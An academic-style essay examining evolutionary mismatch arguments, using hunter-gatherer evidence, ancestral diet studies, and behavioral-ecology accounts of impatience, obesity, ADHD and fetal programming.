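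Egeland counts a trait as resistant only if it has not been maladaptive in the "frequency-weighted sum of environments" since it evolved. If that sum is an ordinary average, the wet specialist qualifies because its average fitness is exactly 1.0, even though its population shrinks by 16 percent every two generations. A measure of resistance should instead use the geometric mean, which accounts for the damage from a few bad generations.

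### What past swings did not prepare people for

Variability selection is a good objection to the claim that people do well only in one ancestral habitat. Egeland uses it against the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa's "Savanna Principle", which predicts that the human brain will struggle with conditions unlike those of the Pleistocene savanna. A lineage that survived repeated changes in its food supply would plausibly tolerate many diets, which fits the good health of the Turkana herders.

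But flexibility helps with only some kinds of change. Swings between woodland and grassland altered where people could find sweet food and how much of it there was. None produced a permanent surplus of sugar, so none would have favored people who lost their taste for sweetness when sugar was always plentiful. Learning doesn't solve the problem either. It makes the old preference easier to satisfy, because people quickly learn where to get sugary food. The sweet taste rewards them at once, while heart disease takes decades to appear.

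New conditions can also make flexibility harmful. The plastic type in the worked example depends on reading its surroundings correctly. If a new, misleading cue reduced *q* to 0.3, its fitness would fall to 0.79, below both the generalist's 0.98 and the specialist's long-run 0.92. Water fleas misled by a pollutant would be harmed in the same way.

Screens may disrupt the body's clock because it adjusts to light. This flexibility is useful when the length of the day changes with the seasons, and for most of human history bright light reliably meant daytime. A bright screen at midnight can shift the clock at the wrong time, which would not happen if the clock ignored light. How much harm this does depends on how bright the screens are and how late people use them, which the climate record can't show. But the record does give a reason to ask which cue a flexible trait relies on before assuming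 that its flexibility will help.

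## Living hunter-gatherers as evidence about the past

Sediment cores can show how often an ancestral landscape dried out, but not how much honey people ate there or how many strangers they met. For facts like these, researchers rely heavily on living and recent hunter-gatherers, also called foragers, who get most of their food from wild plants and animals. The inference from these groups to our ancestors needs three premises:

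- *similarity*: recent foragers live as our ancestors did in the respect at issue;
- *uniformity*: foragers vary little in that respect, so the choice of group matters little;
- *independence*: contact with farmers, herders and states has not changed it.

How well living hunter-gatherers represent past ones can depend on the trait. A group that trades honey for iron can't show how people hunted before iron, but it may still show how far people walk when they have to find their own food.

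Some scholars avoid comparing living foragers with past humans because they think it comes dangerously close to nineteenth-century theories that ranked living peoples from savage to civilized. Richard Lee, who explains this objection in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, spent most of his career studying foragers and still thinks the comparison is worth making. But the warning is fair, because foragers have as long a history as anyone else.

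### The Kalahari debate

The !Kung, a San people of the Kalahari in southern Africa, became the best-known model of Stone Age life after Lee and others published detailed studies of them. In his 1989 book *Land Filled with Flies*, the anthropologist Edwin Wilmsen attacked this use of the !Kung. He argued that San peoples had herded and traded alongside farmers for many centuries. In his view, the decline of the nineteenth-century trade in ivory and ostrich feathers, colonial rule and the growing power of cattle owners pushed them to the bottom of the regional economy. He argued that they lived on wild food because they were poor. If Wilmsen is right, their way of life is largely a product of recent history.

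In a 1990 reply, Jacqueline Solway and Lee accepted that contact was old but denied that it always led to dependence. In one part of the Kalahari, San people had come to depend on their neighbors through the fur trade and work with cattle. Around Dobe, where Lee did his fieldwork, people also traded with outsiders but ran their own affairs and lived mainly on wild food well into the twentieth century. Iron found at an old campsite is evidence of trade, but it doesn't show whether outsiders controlled the people who lived there.

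Both sides were arguing about whether the !Kung were "real" foragers, a question with no single answer. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, more usefully examine particular features of !Kung life. In the 1920s, Bantu-speaking herders moved into the area. Tswana headmen took control of !Kung land with state support, and !Kung families became clients of cattle owners. Louis Fourie wrote in 1928 that !Kung leaders had considerable influence, and both he and Lorna Marshall, who worked there in the 1950s, reported that leadership was hereditary, though Marshall found that leaders could not coerce anyone. Earlier !Kung also belonged to named groups that held rights to land, and they held a six-week initiation that drew young men from 100 kilometers away or more.

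The absence of strong leaders and clans, which made the !Kung look like a relic of early human society, may be partly a result of contact with outsiders. That possibility casts much less doubt on evidence about how far they walked or what wild plants they ate.

Contact has had different effects elsewhere. The Penan of Borneo lived in small mobile groups, which seems to have suited their work collecting rattan, beeswax and edible birds' nests for Chinese traders, though outsiders long considered them exceptionally primitive. The Mbuti of Central Africa got an estimated 60 percent of their calories by trading with farmers. The Hadza of Tanzania and the Aka of the Congo Basin smoke tobacco, a plant native to the Americas.

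The evidence of independence is stronger for the Hadza. Marlowe (2005), in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, reports that they kept their own language and that trade had changed them surprisingly little over the previous century. But in later work cited by Singh and Glowacki, he noted that the Hadza may have had iron for 500 years and that neighboring groups had killed elephants for the ivory trade. Estimates of ancestral meat-eating based on the Hadza therefore have to allow for the loss of elephants.

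### Whether foragers survive only on poor land

Critics also object that farmers took the good land, so recent foragers show only how people live in deserts, forests and the Arctic. Claire Porter and Frank Marlowe tested this in 2007 by comparing the habitats of 186 societies from a standard sample. They used net primary productivity, the plant growth that remains each year after plants have met their own needs. It averaged 600 grams of carbon per square meter for the 36 foraging societies and 737 for the other 150. The difference was not statistically significant, so they rejected the objection.

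That conclusion is too strong, because the averages and spreads they reported put the difference at about 1.7 standard errors, which is compatible with anything from equally productive land to land about 40 percent poorer. *Living on edge* (2006), a post on the archaeology blog Very Remote Period Indeed, quotes their explanation that most of the gap comes from foragers in the far north, where farming is impossible.

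Cunningham, Worthington and colleagues, in *Do modern hunter-gatherers live in marginal habitats?*, repeated the test with 15 years of satellite data instead of five, and with circles of 15 and 120 kilometers around each society. They found no significant difference between the land of foragers and farmers, while herders had the poorest land. The !Kung were an extreme outlier. Their land had about a third of the productivity the model predicted for foragers at their latitude, so their fame has probably distorted the general picture of forager habitats.

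Medupe, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?*, reached the opposite result. They used a larger collection of societies and counted a group as foragers if farming supplied less than 16 percent of its food, where the earlier studies had used 10 percent. Foragers' land was then significantly less productive, even in the smaller standard sample, so the finding is sensitive to the cutoff researchers choose.

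Medupe and colleagues doubt that productivity is a good measure. Much of the plant growth in a rainforest is wood, which people can't eat. In their comparison, foragers and intensive farmers had land of similar productivity, but the farmers usually also had a river or another water source that didn't depend on local rain. The more serious bias is therefore in the kinds of places recent foragers occupy. Singh and Glowacki point out that farmers and states had taken over rich waterside habitats where foragers once lived, such as the Nile valley.

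Foragers who live in a desert were not necessarily driven there by farmers. Marlowe notes that many of the foragers on the least productive land lived in central Australia, and that Australia had no farmers before about 1800.

### Small, mobile and equal bands

According to The Conversation's *The origins of human society are more complex than we thought*, anthropologists developed the usual picture of ancestral society at the 1966 conference Man the Hunter. Singh and Glowacki call this picture the nomadic-egalitarian model. It holds that until about 12,000 years ago, people lived in mobile bands of up to several dozen, stored little food, cooperated mostly within the band, and did not allow some adults to dominate others of the same age and sex. Tooby and Cosmides insisted that the EEA is not a place or a period, yet their 1997 introduction to evolutionary psychology describes our ancestors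 as living in "small, nomadic bands of a few dozen individuals".

The model is a fair summary of averages, but foraging societies vary widely. In Marlowe's sample of 478 foraging societies, the typical local group had about 30 people, and groups in warm climates typically moved camp seven times a year. The nine !Kung camps that Lee recorded in 1964, however, had between 9 and 117 residents. Mbuti bow hunters lived in camps of about 36 people, and Mbuti net hunters in camps of about 150. Some Arctic peoples spent the summer in small mobile camps and the winter in large settled villages. Wengrow and Graeber suggest in *Farewell to the childhood of man* that Ice Age foragers also switched deliberately between hierarchy and equality, which would explain how they could have both grand burials and long periods without rulers.

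Other foragers don't fit the model. Singh and Glowacki list cases from 34 regions where people who didn't farm lived in one place for much of the year, and many of these groups were also large or unequal. The Calusa of Florida lived mainly on fish and shellfish. When the Spanish described them in the 1500s, a hereditary ruler governed their 50 to 60 villages and collected tribute.

It is much less certain how far back such societies go. The rich burials that suggest inherited rank are mostly less than about 35,000 years old and come mainly from Europe and the Mediterranean, and archaeologists still disagree about how to interpret them. For Africa between 130,000 and 40,000 years ago, Singh and Glowacki point to 27 sites where people ate dense, reliable foods such as shellfish. Only four of the sites have the thick heaps of shells that suggest people relied heavily on the coast, and none has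 direct evidence of rank. But the sea is now 120 meters higher than at the coldest point of the last ice age, so any coastal villages from that time are probably under water.

Singh and Glowacki themselves rely on recent foragers when they infer settled, unequal villages from evidence of shellfish use. They observe that foragers with dense, predictable food tend to settle and become unequal, and conclude that earlier people with such food did too. This is better than modeling the past on a single society, because it uses a relationship that recurs in many places.

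The relationship may still depend on technology. Marlowe attributes the ranked societies of the American northwest coast to seasonal salmon runs, which people caught in weirs and preserved in smokehouses. He found that local groups did not tend to be larger on more productive land, and he excludes ranked fishing societies when he models earlier periods. If people 100,000 years ago couldn't store food on that scale, their mussels may not have supported villages. The evidence for varied societies is therefore good for roughly the last 30,000 years and suggestive before that.

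Dense societies could have mattered for selection even if they were rare. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 equal patches of land, of which 499 have 10 to 16 people per 100 square kilometers, like the !Kung, and one has 2,500, like the densest New Guinean fishing societies. Between a quarter and a third of all people would then live in the one dense patch. The ratio of 1 to 499 is invented, so the example shows only that a small share of the land can hold a much larger share of the people.

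These arguments weaken mismatch claims that treat hierarchy or cooperation with strangers as new. Singh and Glowacki think a history of large groups helps explain why people so readily favor strangers who share an arbitrary label, such as a shirt color. Flexible social learning could produce the same behavior even if our ancestors had not lived in villages.

### What foragers eat

In 1985 Boyd Eaton and Melvin Konner, who later helped introduce the term "mismatch", published *Paleolithic Nutrition*, an article that inspired many "Paleo" diets. They estimated that a typical ancestral diet was 35 percent meat and 65 percent plants, and that protein supplied 34 percent of its calories, compared with 12 percent in the American diet of the time.

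Loren Cordain and colleagues reversed the estimated balance between plant and animal foods in 2000. Using the Ethnographic Atlas, a collection of coded descriptions of the world's societies, they found that 73 percent of 229 foraging societies got more than half their food from animals, including fish. Only 14 percent got more than half from gathered plants. They calculated that protein made up 19 to 35 percent of calories in these diets and carbohydrate 22 to 40 percent.

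The anthropologist Katharine Milton replied in the same journal that the Atlas was a weak basis for such calculations. Marlowe, whose data come partly from the Atlas, says most of his percentages are ethnographers' estimates, not measurements. The Atlas also counts small land animals as gathered food, so not all gathered food is plants. Milton's more important argument was that foragers with very different diets were largely free of chronic disease, so there is little reason to recommend one balance of plants and animals over another.

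In 2021 Herman Pontzer and Brian Wood reviewed the evidence again and concluded that warm-climate foragers eat plants and animals in roughly equal proportions. Marlowe's averages show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of societies:

| Estimate | Animal foods | Plant or gathered foods |
|---|---|---|
| Eaton and Konner: typical ancestral diet | 35% | 65% |
| Marlowe: 401 foraging societies worldwide | 64% | 36% |
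| Marlowe: 179 warm-climate societies without horses | 48% | 52% |
| Pontzer and Wood: warm-climate foragers | about 50% | about 50% |

The worldwide sample includes many northern groups, who rely heavily on animal food because few edible plants grow in the cold. Modern humans have lived in very cold regions for only about 30,000 years, so Marlowe leaves Arctic foragers out when he models earlier periods. He also leaves out the bison hunters of the North American plains, who took up hunting on horseback in the 1700s. Without these groups, the average share of animal food in the diet falls from about two-thirds to about half.

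The warm-climate average is still not a natural human diet, because the share of food from gathering ranged from zero to 90 percent among these 179 societies. Even within one society, the Hadza, Pontzer and Wood found that diet changes greatly from month to month as honey, berries, tubers and game become easier or harder to get. A researcher who visited only when honey was plentiful would record a different "ancestral diet" from one who came late in the dry season, when animals gather around the few remaining waterholes.

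Honey also means that eating a lot of sugar for a few weeks is nothing new, though a cheap supply all year is.

### Plants and meat at Taforalt

Archaeologists can check past diets without relying on living foragers, because food leaves chemical traces in bones and teeth. The ratio of heavy to light nitrogen rises at each step of the food chain, so it is higher in meat-eaters than in plant-eaters, while the same ratio for zinc falls. Soil and climate also affect these ratios, so researchers compare humans with animals from the same site, or compare two amino acids from the same piece of bone. The nitrogen ratio changes little from food to eater in one amino acid and a lot in the other, so the gap between them shows a person's place in the food chain regardless of the local soil.

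*Isotopic evidence of high reliance on plant food* (Moubtahij, McCormack and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to teeth and bones from about 17 foragers buried at Taforalt, Morocco, about 15,000 to 14,000 years ago. Farming reached the region only about 7,600 years ago.

On the amino-acid scale, an animal that eats only plants scores about 2 and one that eats only plant-eaters scores about 3. The adults at Taforalt averaged 2.4 and ranged from 2.2 to 2.6. If the scale is linear, they got about 40 percent of their protein from animals, with a range of 20 to 60 percent. Their zinc values were also close to those of the plant-eating animals. Moubtahij and colleagues conclude that plants made up about half of the diet. Plants may have supplied a larger share of the calories, since nitrogen reflects protein intake and acorns have much less protein per calorie than lean meat.

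Other finds at Taforalt also suggest that people there ate a lot of plants. They had a lot of tooth decay, which starchy food encourages, and archaeologists found grinding stones and the charred remains of many wild plants. Cut marks on the bones of Barbary sheep show that they ate meat too. One infant had started eating foods other than breast milk, probably including plants, before its first birthday, whereas recent foragers in Marlowe's sample finished weaning at about two and a half on average.

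An earlier isotope study of the same site concluded that meat was the main food. It measured isotopes in the total nitrogen in bone and found a difference of 4.2 parts per thousand between people and Barbary sheep. Moubtahij and colleagues found a difference of 2.5 parts per thousand between people and plant-eating animals. They argue that the sheep are a poor baseline because their nitrogen isotope values vary a lot, and that the standard interpretation of total nitrogen overestimates how much meat people ate.

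At Buran Kaya, a Paleolithic site in Crimea, the difference of 6.2 looks like a heavy meat diet, but two people from the site scored 2.5 and 2.6 on the amino-acid scale, within the Taforalt range. Some of the contrast between plant-eating Taforalt and meat-eating Ice Age Europe may therefore come from the method. The Taforalt results contradict the claim that everyone before farming lived mainly on meat. But they can't establish a new general ratio, because they come from one late Pleistocene group that probably stored plant food and may have stayed in one place for much of the year.

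### Foragers as proxies for single variables

Marlowe accepts that recent foragers are not copies of our ancestors. He calls it pointless to reconstruct a single type of ancestral society, and he thinks technology is the greatest obstacle to inferring how our ancestors lived from recent foragers, who have harpoons, kayaks, nets and bows that much earlier humans lacked. But foragers are the only people anyone has observed living without farming, and he argues that they are the right humans to compare with other apes in diet, group size or death rates.

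Lea and colleagues offer a similar defense of using subsistence populations as evidence about the past. They say these groups resemble past people in eating little or no processed food, being very physically active, and rarely receiving medical treatment. A comparison on one of these variables doesn't require the Tsimane or the Turkana to resemble Pleistocene people in religion, politics or family life. They don't even have to match the ancestral level exactly, as long as they are closer to it than office workers are.

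The inference is reasonably safe when:

1. many unrelated groups agree, because neighbors who share ancestors or customs may count as only one observation;
2. archaeological evidence agrees;
3. the claim concerns one variable that researchers can measure;
4. contact with outsiders could not have produced the result.

The claim that our ancestors got far more exercise than office workers meets all four conditions. Lea and colleagues cite estimates of 944 minutes a week of moderate to vigorous activity for the Hadza and 924 for the Tsimane, which is more than two hours a day. The two peoples live on different continents, one in dry savanna and the other in wet forest, and get food in different ways.

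Bones provide evidence of how active people were in the past. In 2015 Habiba Chirchir and colleagues reported that the spongy bone inside the joints was dense in earlier humans and became much lighter only in recent people. Timothy Ryan and Colin Shaw found in the same year that ancient foragers from Illinois had denser hip bones than later farmers there. Diet might explain part of the difference, but heavy use also strengthens bone. Contact with the outside world probably makes the activity gap between living foragers and Westerners look smaller than it was in the past, because motorboats and markets make foragers less active. This gap is in exercise, not total energy use, which is similar in the Hadza and Westerners of the same size.

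One mismatch explanation is that humans evolved in equal bands, so ranked workplaces make them ill. The !Kung and the Hadza seem to support it, but unrelated foraging societies vary, from the Hadza, who have no powerful chiefs, to the Calusa, who had a king. The archaeological record for most of the Pleistocene can't show how equal early bands were. Contact may also have removed leaders from the !Kung, the group writers cite most often. "Equality" covers several variables, including food sharing, inherited wealth and the power to give orders, and a society can have one kind without the others. The !Kung, for example, had hereditary leaders who could not coerce anyone.

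A bad job under a bullying manager may damage people's health, and researchers can measure that damage without knowing anything about the Pleistocene. To call it a mismatch, they would have to show that this kind of rank was absent from ancestral societies or did less harm there, and the evidence from recent foragers doesn't show either.

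## Modern behavior as an adaptive response to present conditions

Human behavioral ecologists explain behavior by the conditions people live in now, so they can study a ranked workplace without knowing how equal Pleistocene bands were. They compare the gains and losses of each available action and expect people to tend toward the one with the greatest net benefit. Some behavior that looks like a Stone Age relic may therefore be a sensible response to present conditions. Where that is so, the behavior does not do worse in the novel environment (E2), and premise 3 of the mismatch argument fails.

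### Past adaptations and present payoffs

Symons argued in 1990 that researchers who ask whether behavior raises fitness today learn little about how the mind evolved, because an adaptation may no longer be adaptive. For example, counting the children of people with a strong sweet tooth would not show why humans like sugar.

Behavioral ecologists study people with the methods zoologists use on other animals. The anthropologist Eric Alden Smith describes their subject as the link between ecological factors and adaptive behavior. A study usually starts with a model of the best available choice. In the early 1980s Kristen Hawkes, Kim Hill and James O'Connell estimated how many calories an hour the Aché of Paraguay got from each food they encountered in the forest. To get the highest overall return, a forager should take a food only if it yields more calories per hour of pursuit and preparation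 than the whole trip yields on average. The foods the Aché took fitted this rule well.

The researchers didn't need to know how the Aché reach these decisions. Behavioral ecologists usually treat the mind as a black box and assume that selection made it flexible enough to find good solutions. Evolutionary psychologists doubt that it can find them for problems our ancestors never met. In *Controversies in the evolutionary social sciences*, Smith, Borgerhoff Mulder and Hill (2001) say the two approaches complement each other a good deal but differ substantially in theory and method.

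Suppose a poor man spends a windfall at once. An evolutionary psychologist might say that he has an appetite for immediate rewards that evolved when food rotted and there were no banks. A behavioral ecologist might say that he has good reason to doubt he will ever enjoy his savings. If the appetite is fixed, he will spend just as freely after his prospects improve, but if he is responding to his prospects, he will begin to save. The two views are closer in practice, because the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides also allow for mechanisms that respond to conditions. The schools disagree mostly about how well such mechanisms work outside the range of conditions in which they evolved.

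### Impatience when the future is uncertain

Suppose someone can have 100 pounds now or 150 pounds in ten years, and the only thing that can go wrong is that they die first. If *p* is the yearly risk of death, a reward *A* that arrives after *t* years is worth

$$V = A(1-p)^t.$$

At a risk of 1 percent, the 150 pounds are worth about 136 now, so taking the 100 is a mistake. At 5 percent they are worth about 90, and taking the 100 is sensible. The two options are worth the same at a risk of about 4 percent.

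Poorer people, on average, save less, smoke more, exercise less and have children sooner, in each case giving up a later benefit for an earlier one. In *The behavioural constellation of deprivation*, Pepper and Nettle (2017) argue that poorer people have less control over what happens to them and are less likely to receive delayed rewards, so it makes sense for them to invest less in the future. Other researchers attribute these behaviors to poor impulse control, or to stress that leads to short-sighted decisions.

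The same logic applies to health. If the yearly risk of death never changed with age, average remaining life would be one divided by that risk. For a smoker whose habit adds half a percentage point to the risk, quitting would raise average remaining life from 67 years to 100 if other risks total 1 percent, but only from 18 years to 20 if they total 5 percent. Real risks rise with age, so these figures are not realistic, but they show why someone who expects to die of something else gains less by quitting.

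Nettle had developed a fuller version of this argument in 2010, using a model in which people put as much effort into their health as maximizes their evolutionary fitness. When the uncontrollable risk is 1 percent, they neglect their health enough to bring the total risk to 1.39 percent, and when it is 5 percent, the total rises to 6.15 percent. Poor health can then lead to more neglect, because damage that can't be repaired adds to the uncontrollable risk and makes further effort less worthwhile.

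These risks are much higher than most young adults in rich countries face, even poor ones. About one in a thousand 30-year-old Britons dies each year. Pepper and Nettle point out that people in the poorest tenth of British neighborhoods were 5.7 times as likely to be murdered as people in the richest tenth, but murder kills only one or two Britons in 100,000 a year. The calculation also assumes that money is worthless to someone who dies before it arrives, which is wrong in evolutionary terms because children can inherit savings and carry half of each parent's genes. The last column of this table counts money inherited by a child at half its value.

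| Yearly risk of death | Value now of 150 pounds in ten years | The same, if a child inherits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 149 | 149 |
| 1% | 136 | 143 |
| 4% | 100 | 125 |
| 5% | 90 | 120 |

If the person has an heir, waiting is better even at 5 percent. The mortality argument is therefore stronger for health, which nobody can inherit, than for savings.

Mismatch explanations of steep impatience cannot easily rely on ancestral risk of death. In 2007, Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan estimated that young adults in foraging societies have about a 1 percent chance of dying each year. If our ancestors faced a similar risk, they had about a 10 percent chance of dying within ten years, which alone would not have justified turning down a reward 50 percent larger at the end of that time. A mismatch explanation therefore needs another cause, such as food that spoiled or promises that nobody enforced.

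Pepper and Nettle also count broken promises among the reasons a reward may never arrive, with death as the most extreme. They cite a 2013 experiment in which Celeste Kidd and colleagues offered young children one marshmallow now or two if they waited. Beforehand, an adult had promised the children better art supplies, and either brought them or came back with an excuse. Children who had met the reliable adult waited about 12 minutes on average, and the others about three. The experiment included only 28 children, but the researchers assigned them to the two conditions at random, and the difference was large.

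Evidence from everyday life is harder to interpret. In a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, those in countries with longer life expectancy were more willing to wait for money, but such countries also tend to be richer and have more reliable banks. Earthquake survivors discount future rewards more steeply than other people. This is better evidence because people don't choose whether to experience an earthquake.

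Smoking gives the argument mixed support. After the dangers became widely known, smoking fell sharply in the upper social classes in Britain but not in the lower ones, as Pepper and Nettle would expect. However, they also report that poorer smokers want to quit as much as richer ones and are as likely to use aids to quitting, yet succeed less often. They attribute this to weaker motivation, but someone who tries to quit and fails does not seem to have judged that quitting isn't worth the effort. Addiction under stress would explain the finding at least as well.

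Daly, Ramos and Perry (2017), in *The behavioural constellation of deprivation: Compelling framework, messy reality*, raise three further difficulties. Richer people sometimes abuse drugs more than poorer ones. Poor parents are sometimes eager to educate their children. And people can misjudge the local risk of death so badly that acting on their beliefs could hardly count as appropriate.

To tell plasticity from mismatch, researchers would have to change the chance that people receive delayed rewards and see whether the same people's choices change. If people become more patient after moving to a safer neighborhood or getting a pension they trust, their impatience was a response to conditions. If they still refuse larger rewards that are certain to arrive, the mismatch explanation gains support. Smoking and diet are poorly suited to this test because existing damage to people's health remains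 after their conditions improve. Choices about small sums of money due within a few months would work better.

### Food insecurity and body weight

In 2017 Nettle, Clare Andrews and Melissa Bateson proposed a similar reinterpretation of obesity, the *insurance hypothesis*. Fat protects an animal against food shortages, but carrying it has disadvantages, so animals should store more of it when they cannot count on their next meal. Small birds do this when experimenters make their food unpredictable. In the usual mismatch explanation, people become obese because food is cheap and plentiful. If Nettle and colleagues are right, uncertain access to food also contributes, which could explain why obesity in rich countries is often more common among poor people, who have the least food to spare.

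Nettle and colleagues combined 125 studies of people's weight and their answers to questions such as whether they worried about running out of food. Overall, people with insecure access to food had roughly 20 percent higher odds of being overweight or obese. If 30 percent of people with secure access were overweight or obese, about 34 percent of those with insecure access would be. But the association held only for adult women in high-income countries. Its absence in poor countries makes sense, because people cannot build up fat reserves if they cannot get extra food. The difference between men and women is much harder to explain, and Nettle and colleagues accept that the hypothesis cannot by itself explain who becomes obese.

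These were surveys, so poverty might separately cause both worry about food and a diet of cheap, fattening meals. An experiment could test the insurance hypothesis more directly by giving people the same amount and kind of food on a more dependable schedule. The hypothesis implies that they would lose weight, whereas the schedule should make no difference if food quality alone is responsible.

Even a positive result would not show that the extra weight benefits anyone. A woman who needs 2,200 calories a day and gets only half of that for a week falls short by 7,700 calories, about the energy in one kilogram of body fat. A lean woman already carries ten kilograms of fat or more. Food insecurity in a rich country usually means some bad days before payday rather than months of famine, so a body that responds by adding another 20 kilograms is storing energy for a shortage that is very unlikely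 to happen.

If that is what happens, obesity is both a plastic response and a mismatch. In Griffiths and Bourrat's terms, it is an evolutionary developmental mismatch, like that of the fleas that grow armor because a pollutant smells like predators. Uncertain access to food is a cue that once accompanied a danger of starving but now mostly doesn't. To find out whether the response is still beneficial, researchers would have to compare heavier and leaner women who are equally short of food and see which stay healthier and have more surviving children.

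### Attention-deficit traits in a foraging game

Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) involves distractibility, restlessness and impulsive choices. In *Attention deficits linked with proclivity to explore while foraging*, Barack, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) tested whether such traits could be useful to a forager. In an online game, 457 adults had eight minutes to pick as many berries as they could. Each pick from a bush yielded less than the one before, and moving to a new bush took time. The players also completed a standard ADHD screening questionnaire, and 206 screened positive, according to Newshub's *ADHD could have been evolutionary advantage for early humans* (2024).

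Under the marginal value theorem, a well-known rule in ecology, foragers should leave a patch when its yield falls to the average rate they can get across the whole environment, including travel time. Suppose a bush gives 10 berries on the first pick and 20 percent fewer on each pick after that than on the one before, a pick takes a second, and the next bush is five seconds away. Leaving after five picks gives the best long-run rate, 3.4 berries a second. Someone who stays for ten picks gets 3.0 and someone who leaves after two gets 2.6, so leaving earlier is an advantage only over people who stay too long.

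People in foraging games usually stay too long. In Barack and colleagues' game, the players who screened positive left significantly sooner than the others and collected berries faster, by roughly 16 percent according to press accounts. Everyone left sooner when the next bush was closer, as the theorem predicts.

The sample is a weakness because nearly half the players screened positive, about ten times the rate among adults in general, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ADHD Traits Might Have Helped Hunter-Gatherers Collect More Food While Foraging*. The questionnaire may have picked up many people who were bored or tired. In *ADHD may have been an evolutionary advantage, research suggests*, Barack told The Irish Times (2024) that he wants experiments with diagnosed patients and real foraging, in which moving to a new patch takes far more effort than on a screen. Greater effort would make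 leaving early less profitable. The psychiatrist Annie Swanepoel added that the game had plenty of berries, whereas many early foragers faced scarcity.

Results from other games have been different. *Exploring the steps of learning*, a study of decision-making in ADHD, describes an experiment by Merideth Addicott and colleagues in which adults chose repeatedly among six options that paid out with different probabilities. Participants with ADHD tried inferior options more often, as a forager who likes to explore might, and earned fewer points than the comparison group on all three days. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* reports a modest correlation (0.26) between ADHD symptoms in young people and choosing at random, regardless of the options' value. If Barack's players left early for the same reason, their higher earnings were partly luck, because most people stay too long in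 that game.

The high and low scorers played the same game, so the difference between them is not a flexible response to conditions. Arjun Ramakrishnan, one of Barack's co-authors, said the idea behind the study was that ADHD is "a legacy of the hunter-gatherer world", which is a mismatch hypothesis. The study fits the adaptive reinterpretation of modern behavior only in its claim that the trait is not a defect.

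Testing whether a trait is a mismatch requires comparing people with and without it in both environments. In 2008, Dan Eisenberg and colleagues published such a comparison among the Ariaal, a herding people of northern Kenya, using a variant of the dopamine receptor gene *DRD4* that other researchers had linked to ADHD. Carriers were better nourished than non-carriers among nomadic men but worse nourished among recently settled men, which is the pattern a mismatch would produce. But the sample was small, associations between single genes and behavior have often failed to replicate, and nobody showed that the carriers behaved differently. If plasticity were the explanation instead, the same men would change their behavior when they settled and do about equally well in both places.

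### Whether early life forecasts later life

Some plastic responses begin before birth, as the thrifty phenotype hypothesis proposes for metabolism. Biologists call such a response a *predictive adaptive response* if it benefits the individual later in life because early conditions predict adult ones.

Griffiths and Bourrat also describe an alternative, proposed by Patrick Bateson and Nettle, in which an organism adjusts to the state of its own body without forecasting its environment. An animal that is small and will stay small, for example, does better with a way of life that suits a small body, whatever conditions it later meets. An undernourished fetus might be making this kind of adjustment, or undernourishment might simply have damaged it, without any adaptation.

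The Dutch famine cannot settle which of these accounts is right. In 1998 Anita Ravelli and colleagues published tests of about 700 people born in Amsterdam around the time of the famine. At about age 50, those whose mothers had gone hungry in the middle or last months of pregnancy had somewhat higher blood sugar two hours after a glucose drink. They had grown up with enough to eat, so the cause could be a wrong forecast, in which the body prepared before birth for a scarcity that did not last, but it could also be lasting damage from the hunger. A study of people born around the siege of Leningrad, published in 1997, found no such effect. Food there stayed scarce for longer after the siege, and supporters of the predictive account took this to mean that people whose childhood matched the forecast were spared. This is weak support, because it rests on a single difference between two cities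 that also differed in the length and severity of the hunger.

The two explanations predict different outcomes in a later famine. If the fetus is preparing for scarcity, people born in lean years should cope better with hunger than people born in good years. If hunger does damage, they should cope worse. In 2013 Adam Hayward, Ian Rickard and Virpi Lummaa tested this with parish records from two Finnish populations and records of crop yields. They compared how people born in 50 different years fared in the great famine of the 1860s. Those born when yields were low were less likely to survive the famine and had fewer children during it, especially if they were poor. A further test that Hayward and Lummaa published that year also found no support for the predictive account.

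The result is more striking because a bad year kills the frailest infants. Those who lived to face the famine should therefore have been tougher than average, which would favor the predictive account. However, crop yields are a crude measure of what a pregnant woman ate, and mothers can draw on their own reserves to protect a fetus.

It is also doubtful that human infants can make such forecasts, because they would have to predict conditions decades away. A water flea lives for weeks and can use today's chemical traces to predict the rest of its life. But if harvests in neighboring years have a correlation of 0.8, and it weakens at the same rate with each further year, the correlation after 20 years is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. In 2013 Nettle, Willem Frankenhuis and Rickard modeled the problem mathematically and found that predictive responses to the outside world evolve only when conditions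 persist very strongly from one year to the next. Adjusting to one's own body doesn't have this difficulty, since a stunted child usually becomes a short adult.

Claims that early hardship shapes adult behavior need similar caution. In 2022 Alex Lloyd, Ryan McKay and Nicholas Furl reported that adults with adverse childhoods explored less in an apple-picking game much like Barack's. Clearer Thinking's *Report #13* describes a replication attempt in which the effect went in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

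### Fitness and the choice of story

Gould and Lewontin's complaint about the endless supply of adaptive stories also applies to behavioral ecologists. Nettle is an author of both the impatience argument, which holds that people whose lives are uncertain should invest less in the future, and the insurance hypothesis, which holds that they should store more for it. The two are compatible because a person who may not be alive in ten years has less reason to save, while one who may go hungry next week has more reason to store energy. But most poor people face both kinds of uncertainty. Economists have long argued that people with unpredictable incomes should save more money as a precaution, so a researcher could call either thrift or spending a sensible response to poverty. Either explanation is informative only if the researcher says beforehand which uncertainty matters and measures it.

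Researchers also seldom measure fitness. Barack and colleagues counted berries, the studies of impatience recorded preferences about money, and the studies of food insecurity recorded body weight. Pepper and Nettle are careful to call the behavior "contextually appropriate", meaning understandable given people's circumstances. That is a weaker claim than calling it adaptive, because a smoker's choice could be understandable even if it shortened his life and did not benefit his descendants. The Finnish researchers did measure survival and births, and they found that the supposedly adaptive response brought no advantage.

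Behavioral ecologists can reply that fitness is hard to measure over one lifetime, and that calories or money are reasonable substitutes where they contribute to survival and reproduction. Calories gained per hour were a good substitute for the Aché, who lived on what they could find in the forest. They are a much worse substitute where food is so cheap that eating more of it makes people ill, and wealth is also a worse one wherever richer people do not have more children.

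## Low fertility as the hardest case

The number of children a person has is a more direct measure of fitness than calories or money. If modern behavior is adaptive, people in good circumstances should leave more descendants than people in bad ones. Yet birth rates have fallen across most of the world as people have grown richer. Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the *demographic transition*. According to *Parental Education and Children Ever Born Among Women in Bangladesh*, women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and have about 2.3 now. Other animals generally reproduce more when resources become abundant, as *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* points out.

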